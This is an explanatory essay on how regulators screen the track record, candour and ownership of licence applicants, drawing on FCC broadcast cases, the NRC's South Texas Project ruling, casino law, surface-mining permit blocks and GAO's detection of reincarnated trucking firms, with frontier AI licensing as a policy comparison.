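# Screening the track record and character of developers of high-risk technology

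## What it means to screen the applicant as well as the product

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as running a nuclear reactor, broadcasting on a radio frequency or selling a new drug. The authority attaches conditions, checks whether the holder meets them, and can suspend or withdraw the permission. Arguments about licensing usually concern the product, such as whether a reactor is sound or a drug works, but many licensing laws also require information about the applicant. The US Communications Act, as the Supreme Court quoted it in *Federal Communications Commission v. WOKO, Inc* (1946), requires would-be broadcasters to describe under oath their "citizenship, character, and financial, technical, and other qualifications".

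Applicant screening means judging the person or firm that asks for a licence, as distinct from testing its product or plant. Regulators who do it rely mostly on the applicant's track record, which includes documented violations, accidents, penalties and corrections as well as years without incident. Often they are trying to assess what licensing law calls character, the applicant's disposition to obey the rules and tell the regulator the truth.

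### Products, plants and people

Under product approval, as Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) defines it, a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that show its safety. The paper proposes licensing advanced AI models roughly as the United States licenses aircraft. An aircraft maker proposes a design to the Federal Aviation Administration, the two agree on ground and flight tests, and if the prototypes pass, the maker may produce aircraft to that design. A drug company runs laboratory studies of dosing and toxicity, then trials on thousands of patients, and the Food and Drug Administration takes six to ten months to review the results. In both cases the evidence comes from testing the product, so two companies that submitted the same molecule and the same trial data ought to get the same answer.

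A nuclear plant is harder to treat this way because it is both a design and a business that somebody has to run for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, partly separates its review of the two. Its traditional route gives a company a construction permit and then an operating licence for one plant. A second route, described in POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, lets the agency certify a design or approve a site in advance, and offers a combined licence to build and operate. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC's new hearing rules put a combined-licence application on a simpler hearing track if it relies on a certified design. Once a design is certified, much of what the agency still has to judge is the site and the company.

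The NRC also licenses individual reactor operators through a separate process, which is the subject of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort*. That process assesses whether a particular person can do the job. Applicant screening applies similar scrutiny to a firm, but it looks at the firm's owners, officers and past because a firm cannot take an exam.

Screening applicants is different from regulating firms in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI law should regulate large developers rather than particular models, much as banking and insurance law regulates institutions while drug law regulates drugs. Such rules apply to trustworthy and untrustworthy firms alike, whereas screening also assesses whether a particular firm is trustworthy. One can accept the argument for entity-based rules without wanting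 any inquiry into character.

### When testing the product is not enough

One reason regulators screen the applicant is that serious violations, or the disasters they lead to, are too rare to learn from. Salvador wrote in 2024 that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. With so few deaths, that record would have been nearly useless for working out which airline was the most dangerous. A collision over Washington in January 2025 ended the run. Nuclear power provides even less evidence, since its worst commercial accident in the United States is still the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. So regulators count smaller and more common problems, like late reports and botched maintenance. This assumes that small lapses and large accidents share causes, which is plausible but should be checked.

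The other condition is that rules cannot fully specify good conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast a bank with a drug company. A drug already made usually won't become riskier because of something its maker does next, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, resemble the bank. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm carelessly, fail to vet new staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety check, and no test of a finished model would reveal any of this. It is also hard to write rules for the models themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as one reason for considering licences that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. When regulators cannot list the right actions in advance, the firm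 has to choose them, so its character and track record matter.

Where neither condition holds, product testing can provide most of the protection needed. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The product contained a lethal solvent, and more than 100 people died. Any toxicity test would have caught the problem without an assessment of the manufacturer's character, and Congress responded by requiring firms to submit evidence that new drugs were safe.

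### Prediction, incentive and reliance

Regulators and courts give three different reasons for counting an applicant's past, and the reasons do not always recommend the same decision.

The most familiar reason to screen applicants is that past conduct helps predict future conduct. According to the *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reaffirmed in a 1951 dispute over the radio station WBAL that a broadcaster's past performance is the most reliable indicator of its future performance. That policy helped incumbents, since one with a good record could beat a newcomer who was ahead on other counts. But an incumbent can also lose its licence because of its record. In 1990 the FCC decided that any felony conviction was relevant to whether a licensee would follow the agency's rules, because it was concerned with "a propensity to comply with the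 law generally".

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, faced a hard test of that idea in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000). The FCC had revoked the licences of three companies with radio stations in Missouri and Indiana after their sole owner, Michael Rice, was convicted of sexually abusing children. The companies objected that there was no nexus, or link, between his crimes and the duties of the licence. The judges answered that it was "hardly irrational" to think a man who broke the law so gravely would also break rules requiring honesty with the FCC. They added that events had borne this out, because the companies had told the agency Rice was out of management when he was extensively involved in it.

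That is enough legally, but it is weak support for predicting conduct, because the court was asking only whether the FCC had acted unreasonably, and it cited no figures on whether felons break broadcasting rules more often than other people. For past misconduct to predict future violations, it has to reflect something lasting in the firm, so a change of owners or managers weakens the prediction. The misconduct also has to carry over from one kind of rule to another, and the record has to reflect what the firm did rather than how hard inspectors looked.

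The incentive rationale for screening is that firms behave because a bad record will count against them later. It applies even if past violators are no likelier than anyone else to offend again, because penalizing them deters other firms. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1946 when it excused the FCC for suddenly becoming severe, remarking that years of compromising with deception had not seemed to discourage it. The rationale works only if the firm expects to return for a renewal or another approval, violations come to light, and the firm cannot shed its record. It fails completely with a reincarnated applicant, a firm with a bad record that reapplies under a new name or company.

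Screening applicants also requires a believable threat to refuse them or impose conditions on them. Alfred Sikes, then chairman of the FCC, wrote to a congressman that "there is no scarcity of law-abiding citizens interested in being broadcast licensees" and concluded that the agency could set a higher standard (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI. A government that wants those firms' products may find it hard to refuse one of them outright, but it could still credibly threaten extra inspections or conditions.

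One reason to screen the applicant is that the regulator relies on what the firm reports. If the agency cannot check most of it, the firm's honesty matters, whatever the lie was about. The classic case is WOKO, a radio station in Albany, New York, whose service everyone seems to have found acceptable. For about twelve years it hid the fact that a vice-president of the Columbia Broadcasting network and his family owned 24 per cent of its shares, and its general manager gave false testimony to conceal this. The FCC refused to renew the licence. An appeals court reversed the refusal, partly because the agency had not shown that the truth would have changed any decision, but the Supreme Court sided with the agency. "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed," Justice Jackson wrote, though he allowed that the FCC could have chosen to forgive a station with a good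 enough record of service.

Nuclear licensing boards have taken the reliance rationale further. The Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* describes a case in which a geology professor told a utility's resident engineer about serious faulting at the site of its planned reactors in Virginia. The engineer did not see the significance and told no one above him. The board held the company responsible for knowing about the faulting anyway, reasoning that a firm could otherwise escape its duties because its own staff had failed to pass information on. Under the reliance rationale, then, an applicant needs both honest executives and staff who report problems to them.

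The reasons for screening an applicant can give different weight to the same violation. Suppose a company broke the rules under owners who have since sold it. The violation does little to predict how the company will behave now. Counting it still preserves the incentive to comply, because otherwise a company could clear its record through a sale. It hardly affects whether the regulator can rely on the applicant, so long as the new owners disclosed it.

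### Disclosure, scrutiny and oath

Regulators act on these reasons with three instruments. In one, the applicant discloses its owners, directors and past violations, usually over a look-back period, the number of years of conduct that the regulator counts. The owners include every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who ultimately owns or controls a share of the firm, directly or through other firms, such as WOKO's hidden shareholder.

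Escalating scrutiny means more inspections, conditions or penalties for a firm because of its earlier violations. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* describes a version in which every plant gets a minimum "baseline" of inspections, and the agency adds increasingly intensive ones when a plant's performance drops below set thresholds.

In an officer certification, a named senior person signs a statement that a filing is true or that the firm complies with the rules, often under penalty of perjury. Regulators call a false, misleading or incomplete statement a lack of candour and treat it as misconduct in itself.

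An invented company, Tarn Valley Isotopes, applies for a licence to process radioactive material for hospitals. Its application discloses that a man who owns 30 per cent of it through a holding company once ran a firm that lost a waste permit. The lost permit counts as part of the track record, but there is no lack of candour because he disclosed it. The regulator grants the licence and doubles the usual inspections for two years. Each year the head of operations swears that the plant's log of leaks is complete. In the second year an inspector finds two small leaks missing from the log. The leaks alone would have earned a minor penalty. The false sworn statement is much worse, because the regulator relies on the log for everything its inspectors don't see. The regulator increases inspections again, and at renewal it must decide whether to keep licensing a company that ran its plant fairly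 well but lied about the leaks. If the owners close Tarn Valley and reapply under a cousin's name, the screening will work only if someone notices the connection.

### Should a good rule need a good licensee?

The main objection to screening applicants is that a well-made rule should keep the public safe even when the licensee is dishonest. On this view, the regulator should set a standard, inspect against it and punish breaches, without judging the applicant's character. The appeals court in the WOKO case leaned this way when it suggested that the FCC should have examined the quality of the station's service. Another worry is that character screening could be abused. In *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees* (1957), the Yale law professor Ralph Brown called character an "amorphous" trait. He described rival applicants for television licences digging up remote misconduct to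 use against each other, in one case a cinema prize draw from the 1930s, and an FCC that had begun asking about political associations. He thought violations of law were a more objective measure than most of what people mean by character, though not an automatic one.

Inspectors see only a small part of what a licensee does. The NRC has said that it would be impossible to review every aspect of a licensee's performance, so it inspects samples. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, puts the audited share at about 5 per cent of activities. Elsewhere the group infers that, all else equal, each problem an inspector finds implies another 19 that nobody caught. That multiplier is probably too high, since the NRC chooses its samples partly by risk and the tasks it skips should be safer on average. But even a considerably lower multiplier would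 mean that inspectors miss many problems.

The objector would naturally call for more inspection, but inspection is expensive. The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered* reported roughly 4,500 hours of NRC inspection at one Maryland nuclear plant in 2018, or about one inspector-hour for every two hours of the year, at a plant with two inspectors already assigned full-time. Policy has lately been moving toward less inspection. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reported an internal NRC proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, though the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. Plants already send the agency their own performance indicators every three months. The fewer hours inspectors work, the more the regulator relies on such reports and the people who write them.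 Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the operator's self-inspections at Fukushima had overlooked safety problems.

The objection is still partly right, because the reply supports screening applicants only when much is hidden from the regulator and the applicant's record offers some evidence about it. If a test can settle the matter, as a toxicity test would have in 1937, a character inquiry adds expense and room for prejudice.

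Screening also produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a sound applicant that the regulator wrongly flags, and a false negative is a future violator that it wrongly passes. The base rate is the share of all applicants who would go on to commit a serious violation. Where it is very low, as it tends to be in the fields where screening looks most attractive, even a careful regulator can flag more sound applicants than future violators. False negatives are also easier to see than false positives. A violator who got through will sooner or later cause trouble that people can trace back to the decision, but a sound firm that the regulator turned away never gets to show that it would have behaved. Firms that the regulator was right to refuse can complain too, so a complaint alone does not show that the regulator made a mistake.

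## Writing the standard: what "character" means in law

Legislatures have mostly written very little about what "character" means. Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *License applications*, lets the NRC ask for whatever it needs to judge an applicant's technical and financial qualifications, its citizenship and "the character of the applicant". The Act doesn't define character. Section 308(b) of the Communications Act gives the FCC a similar list for broadcasters, but it refers to the applicant's qualifications "to operate the station". A lawyer can use those extra words to argue that the FCC should consider only conduct that bears on running a station.

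Airlines have to show something more specific. The Department of Transportation (2025) restated in an order on one commuter carrier that such carriers must be "fit, willing, and able" to perform their service. The department takes fitness to mean enough money, competent managers and "compliance disposition", which is roughly character without the moral overtones. The department's information packet for applicants lists evidence of compliance disposition under its own heading, alongside ownership, management and finances. That evidence can come from outside aviation rules. According to Business Journal Daily's *DOT Encouraged but Wants More Info from ADI*, the department tentatively found the charter airline ADI unfit because of a fraud finding against its sole owner and his failure to disclose it.

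New Jersey's casino law is much stricter. The State of New Jersey's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021) require each applicant to establish "good character, honesty and integrity" by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than "more likely than not" but lighter than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the State of New Jersey's *Casino license* (2023), the state must refuse a licence on listed grounds, including failure to prove one's qualifications and withholding or misstating a material fact.

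General testimonials carry limited weight against specific acts. In *In Re Tufi Application*, an administrative law judge found that the applicant had lied to customs officials about $37,000 in cash he was carrying for another man, and had later lied to the state's investigators about other money. Tufi's character witnesses, some of them from the casino regulators' own staff, vouched for his honesty, but the court observed that they had not addressed the specific charges.

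Under the British *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which covers fertility clinics and embryo research, each licence has one "person responsible" who supervises the work. The regulator must be satisfied that this person has the character the supervision requires, so the standard depends on the job. The person responsible must then make sure that everyone else working under the licence is suitable, which leaves much of the screening to the licensee.

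### The South Texas Project

The Atomic Energy Act does not define "character". A licensing board, the panel that hears contested applications, had to decide what the word meant when Houston Lighting & Power (HL&P) applied to run the South Texas Project, two reactors near Bay City, Texas. The contractor Brown & Root was designing the plant, building it and managing construction. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Houston Lighting & Power Company, et al* (1985), agency staff carried out more than seventy inspections and investigations over about six years and issued more than forty notices that the company had broken a rule or a voluntary commitment. A special investigation that ended in February 1980 identified 22 violations and confirmed allegations that people on the site had harassed and intimidated quality inspectors. HL&P accepted most of the findings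 and paid a $100,000 penalty. Two citizens' groups wanted a separate hearing. The commissioners who head the agency refused, but they told the licensing board to decide early whether the company's conduct was bad enough to deny it an operating licence.

The board began by separating character from competence (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984), although the NRC staff and HL&P had both argued that nobody could evaluate one without the other. In the board's view, competence covers the skill, experience, organisation and procedures that an applicant needs to build a plant properly and run it safely. Character is, among other things, a measure of how likely the applicant is to use them. An applicant must have both, and extra strength in one does not make up for a shortage of the other.

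The board then had to choose which traits to consider. Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, the group opposing the licence, proposed foresight, judgment, perception, resolve, integrity and values. The board thought this would only replace one vague label with six. It required a connection between a trait and the performance standards in nuclear law, and said it would infer traits from the company's conduct. So it examined whether HL&P had complied with the rules, how it had reacted to violations, whether it had kept responsibility for the project and whether it had stayed informed. Candour mattered most, because the NRC depends on what licensees tell it. The commissioners had warned in 1983 that even planning a deliberate false statement would be evidence of bad character.

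The opponents also argued that character barely changes, so HL&P's past should settle the matter. The board replied that new managers, education and experience can all change a company, and that its job was to predict conduct under the licence, not to punish. It accepted that some defects, such as intentional dishonesty that management condoned, might be beyond repair without a "radical change" in who controlled the company.

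Applying this test, the board looked first at statements in HL&P's safety report that did not match how workers had actually packed and tested the soil fill. A false statement breaks NRC law even if the applicant makes it innocently. But the board thought knowledge and intent mattered when judging character, and it found neither. The NRC's resident inspector testified that HL&P's record of reporting construction faults was probably better than that of any other utility where he had worked.

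The repeated violations and the harassment were harder to excuse, and the board blamed them on inexperience. Brown & Root's general managers needed three to six months to become fully effective but stayed only eight months on average. HL&P's executives received plenty of information about the project but often could not interpret it. The board credited HL&P for replacing Brown & Root in 1981 with two contractors who had more experience, though it acknowledged that improving quality control was not the express purpose. It concluded that HL&P's character would not bar a licence. The company's competence before the 1980 investigation had been questionable, and without later changes might have been grounds for refusal.

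These findings were provisional because the board still had to hear evidence about a consultant's study of Brown & Root's engineering, including whether HL&P had passed it on promptly. In 1985 an NRC appeal board approved the legal test and the decision to weigh remedial measures but declined, while the record was still open, to say whether HL&P met the test.

A sceptic could object that the board blamed too much on inexperience. The opponents saw the same failures as signs of bad character, but the board attributed them to incompetence, which HL&P could fix by hiring people. The board also held that sincere attempts to correct problems count in an applicant's favour whether or not they succeed, which helps any company that makes a show of reform after inspectors catch it. And all the testimony came from witnesses for HL&P and the NRC staff, because the opponents had dropped their planned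 witnesses after Brown & Root left.

Still, the distinction between competence and character seems worth keeping, because a company that tries to follow the rules and fails needs better engineers, while one that doesn't try may need new owners. The weakness was in the evidence about whether HL&P's failures were of competence or character.

### The FCC narrows its test and then widens it

For years the FCC had no written definition of character. In *Contemporary Media v. Fed. Commun. Comm'n*, the case about the owner convicted of child abuse, the court noted that the agency had considered a wide range of factors and sometimes reached inconsistent results. The agency opened an inquiry in 1981. According to the FCC's *Character evaluation of broadcast applicants* (2016), it adopted its first comprehensive policy, which lawyers call the 1986 statement, in December 1985.

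That statement narrowed the test sharply. *FCC Modifies Rule on Criminals, Licenses* (Roanoke Times, 1990) reported that the FCC would consider only felony convictions that seemed directly linked to an applicant's propensity to tell the truth and obey FCC rules. The Los Angeles Times reported that the policy excluded crimes unrelated to the FCC, including murder. It also excluded civil consent decrees, which are court orders that end a lawsuit by agreement, usually without an admission of wrongdoing.

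There was a good case for this policy. Applicants could tell in advance what would count against them, and rivals had less reason to dig up remote misconduct, a practice Brown had complained about in 1957. The FCC also had more expertise in broadcasting than in judging morals. But the policy was hard to defend politically, because officials had to justify licensing a murderer. Representative John Dingell pressed FCC chairman Alfred Sikes about it in December 1989, and in May 1990 the commission made all felony convictions relevant again.

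Sikes's point that law-abiding applicants were plentiful suggests that the FCC could refuse felons with little loss, but it does not establish the link between felonies and rule-breaking that the 1986 statement had required.

The wider policy does not make every felony an automatic bar. Broadcast Law Blog describes a case in which the FCC sent the licence renewals of several Alabama radio stations to a hearing because their owner had been convicted of felony ethics violations, committed while he was a state legislator. The offences had nothing to do with radio, and the hearing was meant to decide how the convictions should affect his fitness to hold the licences.

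### The drafter's choices

The FCC's history illustrates the choice between an open standard and a closed list. An open word like "character" lets a regulator deal with misconduct that nobody foresaw, but it also lets two regulators treat the same conduct differently. A closed list is predictable and easy to apply, which matters when there are thousands of applicants, but it will have gaps that a clever applicant can exploit.

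New Jersey combines a general requirement of good character with a list of grounds for mandatory refusal. That looks like the better design if the list is short and limited to conduct that would almost always justify refusal, such as lying on the application. Regulators can then publish the factors they consider under the general requirement, as the South Texas board in effect did.

The drafter must also decide whether to count allegations or only proven misconduct. Requiring a conviction or an agency finding gives the applicant a chance to answer the charge, but reaching one can take years, and the company may be operating all that time. In a case about restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal board refused to make a final judgment on the licensee's integrity because the Justice Department was still investigating and the record was incomplete.

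The South Texas commissioners instead sent unproven allegations to a licensing board, which heard evidence and made its own findings. This was fairer than acting on the allegations directly, but it was slow. The hearings ran on and off from May 1981 to June 1982, and the character question was still unresolved in 1985.

A hearing can also protect the regulator from outside pressure. *Atx Inc v. United States Department of Transportation* records that an official wanted a judge to hear a new airline's application partly because the result would be "more insulated from political or other pressures". The judge found that the airline lacked compliance disposition. On balance, it seems right to let allegations trigger an inquiry but to count only the findings of that inquiry or of a court.

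Requiring a nexus between past misconduct and the licensed activity protects applicants from prejudice and keeps regulators to subjects they understand. The argument for considering general morality, which the FCC acted on in 1990, is that someone who breaks other laws is more likely to break the regulator's rules too. But a nexus can be stretched. If the regulator relies on the applicant's honesty, almost any lie, to anyone, has some connection to the licence. A drafter who wants a real limit should specify the link, for example to the duties of the licence or to truthfulness with public authorities. Constitutional law also limits inquiries into character, and a tighter nexus makes it easier to stay within those limits.

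The burden of proof matters when the evidence is thin, as it usually is in screening. Suppose that licensing a bad applicant causes society a loss of B and refusing a sound one causes a loss of G. If the regulator puts the probability that the applicant is sound at p, the expected loss is (1 − p)B from licensing and pG from refusing. The regulator should grant the licence only if p is greater than B/(B + G). This threshold is 50 per cent when the two mistakes are equally harmful and 90 per cent when licensing a bad applicant is nine times as harmful.

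No court sets the burden with this formula, but it reflects the reasoning behind New Jersey's rule. The NCJRS, the US Justice Department's reference service, describes a law that aims to keep out people with criminal backgrounds and links to organised crime, who tend to hide what they have done. Applicants also know far more about their own past than the state does. But a sound new firm may still lack the history to reach a 90 per cent threshold, so a heavy burden favours incumbents.

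In nuclear licensing, it is not entirely clear who bears the burden of proof. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's board needed "reasonable assurance" that HL&P would obey the rules, which suggests that the applicant must show this. But the appeal board endorsed an earlier ruling that a licence can be refused over faulty quality control only on a finding that the faults can be neither corrected nor overcome well enough to judge whether the plant is sound. In practice, this makes it hard to refuse a licence for a half-built plant.

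Finally, a legal test of character can cover the firm, the people who run it, or both. *Title 14* of the Code of Federal Regulations covers both for airlines. Its "key personnel" include directors, vice-presidents, the chief pilot and even part-time advisers to management. Its "relevant corporations" include airlines in which the applicant's directors once held a substantial interest.

Individuals are worth examining because they carry their habits from one firm to the next. Firms are too, because their incentives and routines can outlast any manager. If the law covers only individuals, a company can clear itself by sacking someone. The South Texas board tried to weigh both. It said few employees have enough responsibility to affect an organisation's character, and that regulators should consider the person's role, how serious and frequent the misconduct was, and what the firm did on discovering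 it. Removing a bad employee could count in the firm's favour.

The Department of Transportation found a way to keep firms from blaming all misconduct on one person. The general counsel of Boston-Maine Airways had filed forged financial documents while the airline was seeking certification. The department reasoned that senior managers either had failed to oversee the process, which showed poor management, or had kept quiet knowing that the department was relying on false information, which showed a lack of compliance disposition. The D.C. Circuit (2009) upheld the airline's loss of its certificate on this ground alone. The department did not need to prove which explanation was true, because either one showed a failing in the company.

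### Three hard cases

Suppose that the chief executive of Tarn Valley Isotopes, the invented company that processes radioactive material, has a conviction for evading income tax. Under the FCC's 1990 policy such a felony would be relevant, and a hearing would decide how much it mattered. The 1986 policy is harder to apply, because tax evasion has nothing to do with the FCC but usually involves lying to a government agency. Under the South Texas test, the lie supplies the nexus, because candour was the trait that mattered most to that board. A conviction for filing late would be much weaker evidence, so a regulator should read the judgment to find out what the executive did instead of relying on the name of the offence. His position also matters, because the same conviction in a junior technician would reveal little about the company.

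Suppose Tarn Valley has paid to settle a claim that it falsified waste records, without admitting anything. The 1986 FCC policy would have ignored such a consent decree. Some innocent firms settle because a trial costs more, and if settlements counted as heavily as verdicts, firms would fight more cases to the end. But ignoring settlements lets a rich company buy a clean record, while a poorer one that goes to trial and loses carries the finding for years. The regulator should require disclosure and treat the settlement as a lead. It can then examine the waste records and make its own finding, as the South Texas board did with the alleged false statements. Examining them will be expensive, so it makes sense only for recent and serious claims. A burden like New Jersey's would reduce the cost, because the applicant would have to produce the documents.

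The last case is a safety lapse that broke no rule. Tarn Valley's technicians report that the door of a shielded cabinet sometimes sticks open. No regulation covers the door, and managers do nothing for eight months. Nobody gets hurt. A closed list of violations would not include this lapse, but it would count under the South Texas approach, which covers whether managers stayed informed and how they reacted to problems. NRC staff had also been issuing HL&P with notices of deviation, which the agency uses for failures to keep voluntary commitments, so some lapses that were not violations were already on formal record.

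Tarn Valley could fairly complain that it had no notice that the door would count. In practice, a company with careful incident reports will also look worse than one that writes nothing down. A regulator can deal with much of this by leaving the report out of the record and counting only what managers did after they read it. It would then have to ask why they delayed the repair. If they did not understand the danger, the company has a competence problem, and training or a licence condition may be enough. If they understood it and decided that the repair could wait until the next budget, that is evidence about character, and the best proof is probably a memo in the company's own files.

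## Finding out who owns and runs the applicant

A regulator can only judge the character of people and companies it knows about, so the application form has to ask who they are. An applicant with something to hide will answer as narrowly as the wording allows.

### Whom to name

Officers and directors go on the list because they decide how the company behaves, and parent companies because they can overrule those decisions. Affiliates, the other companies under the same parent, are worth listing because a bad record may belong to one of them rather than to the applicant. Past owners are the easiest to forget, but someone who sold his shares last month may have been in charge when the violations happened, and the buyer may be a relative.

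In *National Mining Association v. United States Department of the Interior* (1999), the D.C. Circuit described the disclosures that American coal law requires. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a corporate applicant must name every officer and director, and anyone who holds 10 per cent or more of any class of its voting stock. It must also give every name under which it, a partner or a principal shareholder ran a surface mine in the previous five years. An honest company can answer this in a few lines, and regulators can look in old permits for names that a dishonest one leaves out.

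### Ownership thresholds

Application forms require applicants to name only shareholders whose stake exceeds a threshold, because a company on the stock market may have thousands of shareholders, most of whom have no say in how it runs a plant. A lower threshold makes it harder for owners to hide but creates more paperwork. Whatever the threshold, an owner who knows it can keep their stake just below it.

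Companies also own other companies, so the regulator needs a rule for indirect stakes. Suppose that applicants must name every owner of 5 per cent or more, and that a fund owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 8 per cent of an invented applicant, Tarn Valley Isotopes. If the regulator multiplies the stakes along the chain, the fund has 0.60 × 0.08 = 0.048, or 4.8 per cent, and Tarn Valley need not name it. But with 60 per cent of the holding company, the fund can choose the directors who decide how to vote the whole 8 per cent. A control rule attributes the full 8 per cent to the fund, so Tarn Valley must name it.

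Both figures are correct. The fund would receive $48,000 of a $1 million dividend from Tarn Valley, but it would direct 8 per cent of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. Screening is about who can influence the applicant's conduct, so the control figure is usually the better one. The gap between the two figures widens as the chain of ownership gets longer. Someone who owns 51 per cent of a company that owns 51 per cent of another, and so on for five links, controls the last company with an economic stake of about 3.5 per cent.

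A control rule can also miss influential owners, depending on where the drafter sets the threshold for control. If the fund owned 40 per cent of the holding company and hundreds of small investors owned the rest, the fund would probably win most shareholder votes, but a rule with a 50 per cent threshold would attribute nothing to it. A sensible form would require applicants to report the larger of the multiplied stake and the controlled votes, and to list separately anyone who can direct the company by other means.

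The ownership stake at which an applicant must name an owner can also be much lower than the stake at which the owner's record counts against the applicant. The D.C. Circuit drew this distinction in a case about coal regulation. Regulators had defended presuming control at 10 per cent ownership partly because the Act requires disclosure at 10 per cent. The court answered that a duty to disclose a relationship does not imply a presumption of control.

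### The surface-mining permit block

A strip mine operator could profit by digging out the coal, abandoning the site without paying to restore it, and starting again elsewhere. Congress tried to stop this in section 510(c) of the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. An applicant must list its violation notices from the previous three years. Regulators may not issue a permit while any surface coal mine "owned or controlled by the applicant" is in violation, unless the applicant proves that it has corrected the violation or is correcting it.

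In a 1990 book that the Department of the Interior later quoted, legal commentators McElfish and Beier called the block the strongest single disincentive to abandoning a site, since it can keep an operator from ever mining again. They added that it works only if regulators know of every state and federal violation and can trace the direct and indirect links between violators and applicants.

The Applicant/Violator System is a national database, run from Lexington, Kentucky, for tracing those links. States issue most of the permits, so without shared records an operator could leave damage in one state and apply for a permit in another. Congress pushed states to take part by denying reclamation grants to any that refused. The industry challenged the rules for using the database, but the court dismissed the case in 2001, according to ELR's case digest, *National Mining Ass'n v. Department of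 the Interior* (2001).

The longer dispute was over how broadly to define "owned or controlled." The Office of Surface Mining's *Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Permit Approval* (1988) defined the phrase broadly. Under this rule, regulators looked at the companies the applicant owned, the applicant's owners, and everything else those owners controlled. The National Mining Association, the industry's trade body, challenged the rule in court.

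In *National Mining Association v. United States Department of the Interior* (1997), the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. The judges reasoned that Congress's words, "owned or controlled by the applicant", did not cover violations by the applicant's owners. The government pointed out that the law on reclamation grants mentioned violations by "those who control the applicants". The court replied that the same law told states to withhold permits in accordance with section 510(c), which it found clear. The court did allow regulators to disregard the company on the form and identify the real applicant behind it in cases of subterfuge.

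The agency reissued the rule without the part that reached up to the applicant's owners, and the industry sued again. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit ruled partly for each side. It agreed that regulators could trace control down from the applicant through any number of intermediaries. But a violation at a company the applicant no longer controlled could not block a permit unless there was a pattern of wilful violations. The court reasoned that a former owner has no power to clean up the site. This suggests that the ordinary permit block is mainly meant to get land restored, and that character matters only under the clause on wilful violators.

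The judges also struck down the agency's presumptions that officers, directors and anyone holding between 10 and 50 per cent of a company controlled it unless they proved otherwise. In the court's view, a regulator may presume one fact from another only when the presumed fact is "so probable that it is sensible and timesaving" to assume it. Many directors and 10 per cent shareholders do not control their companies. The court kept the presumption for general partners and for people who can commit a company's assets.

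The Office of Surface Mining's *Ownership and Control; Permit and Application Information* (2007), which resulted from a settlement with the industry, defines ownership as holding more than 50 per cent on record and counts it only one level down. If Company A owns 51 per cent of Company B, and B owns 51 per cent of Company C, a violator, ownership alone does not block A's permit. Control can still block it at any depth, and a controller is anyone able to determine how the mine operates. The office kept this test open-ended because operators could reorganise to escape any fixed list. It made the disclosure questions objective, however, because applicants had risked punishment for omitting people whom regulators only later decided were controllers.

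Environmental groups objected that control is harder to prove than ownership, so the change would make it slower and more expensive to pursue remote subsidiaries. The office conceded that ownership may be easier to establish, but said regulators would have to enforce the rules regardless of the time and cost. The groups seem right about the cost, but the open test is still better, provided regulators have the staff to use it.

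The 1997 ruling left a larger gap. Suppose that a man owns Company A, which has abandoned a mine. If Company A applies for another permit, the block applies. If he sets up Company B to apply instead, Company B doesn't own or control Company A, so regulators must either prove subterfuge or issue the permit. They can still fine Company A or order it to stop work, though fines do little against a company with no money left. The court may well have read the statute correctly, but the statute is poorly designed for screening. It checks the businesses an applicant owns or controls, while a person fleeing a bad record is much more likely to own or control the applicant.

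### Reincarnated trucking firms

Starting again under a new identity is easier in trucking because the business isn't tied to a particular piece of land. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which registers American trucking and bus companies, calls firms that do this "chameleon carriers". They are the trucking version of reincarnated applicants.

Some companies made little effort to hide their links to a predecessor. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified 20 bus companies that were probably reincarnations of earlier ones. GAO found that one California company had opened in a shop with its banned predecessor's brochures and business cards on the counter. Another operated from a church, next door to its predecessor in the church's school.

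The FMCSA had by then begun vetting new bus companies and household movers, after a fatal bus crash at Sherman, Texas, in 2008. These two groups made up about 2 per cent of new applicants. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) asked whether a computer could pick out suspicious applicants in the other 98 per cent. GAO compared everyone who registered from 2005 to 2010 with every carrier on file since 1974, using seven items: company name, officer's name, Social Security number, employer tax number, Dun & Bradstreet business number, phone and address. Each pair of firms got a score:

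(name × officer) + 2 (Social Security) + 2 (tax number) + 2 (business number) + phone + 0.5 (address)

Each item counts as 1 if the two firms match and 0 if they don't. Firms with the same name, officer, Social Security number and phone number score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Firms that share only a name and an address score 0.5, because a shared name adds nothing unless the officer matches too. The weights reflect how often matches occur by chance. More than 10 million pairs of carriers shared an address, but only 201 pairs shared a Social Security number.

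An applicant made the list only if the older company it matched also had a motive to hide. Before the applicant registered, the older company must have filed for bankruptcy, had a severe crash, been fined by the FMCSA, been ordered off the road, or received a failing safety rating. One applicant matched an older company on six items but was left off the list because that company had none of these problems.

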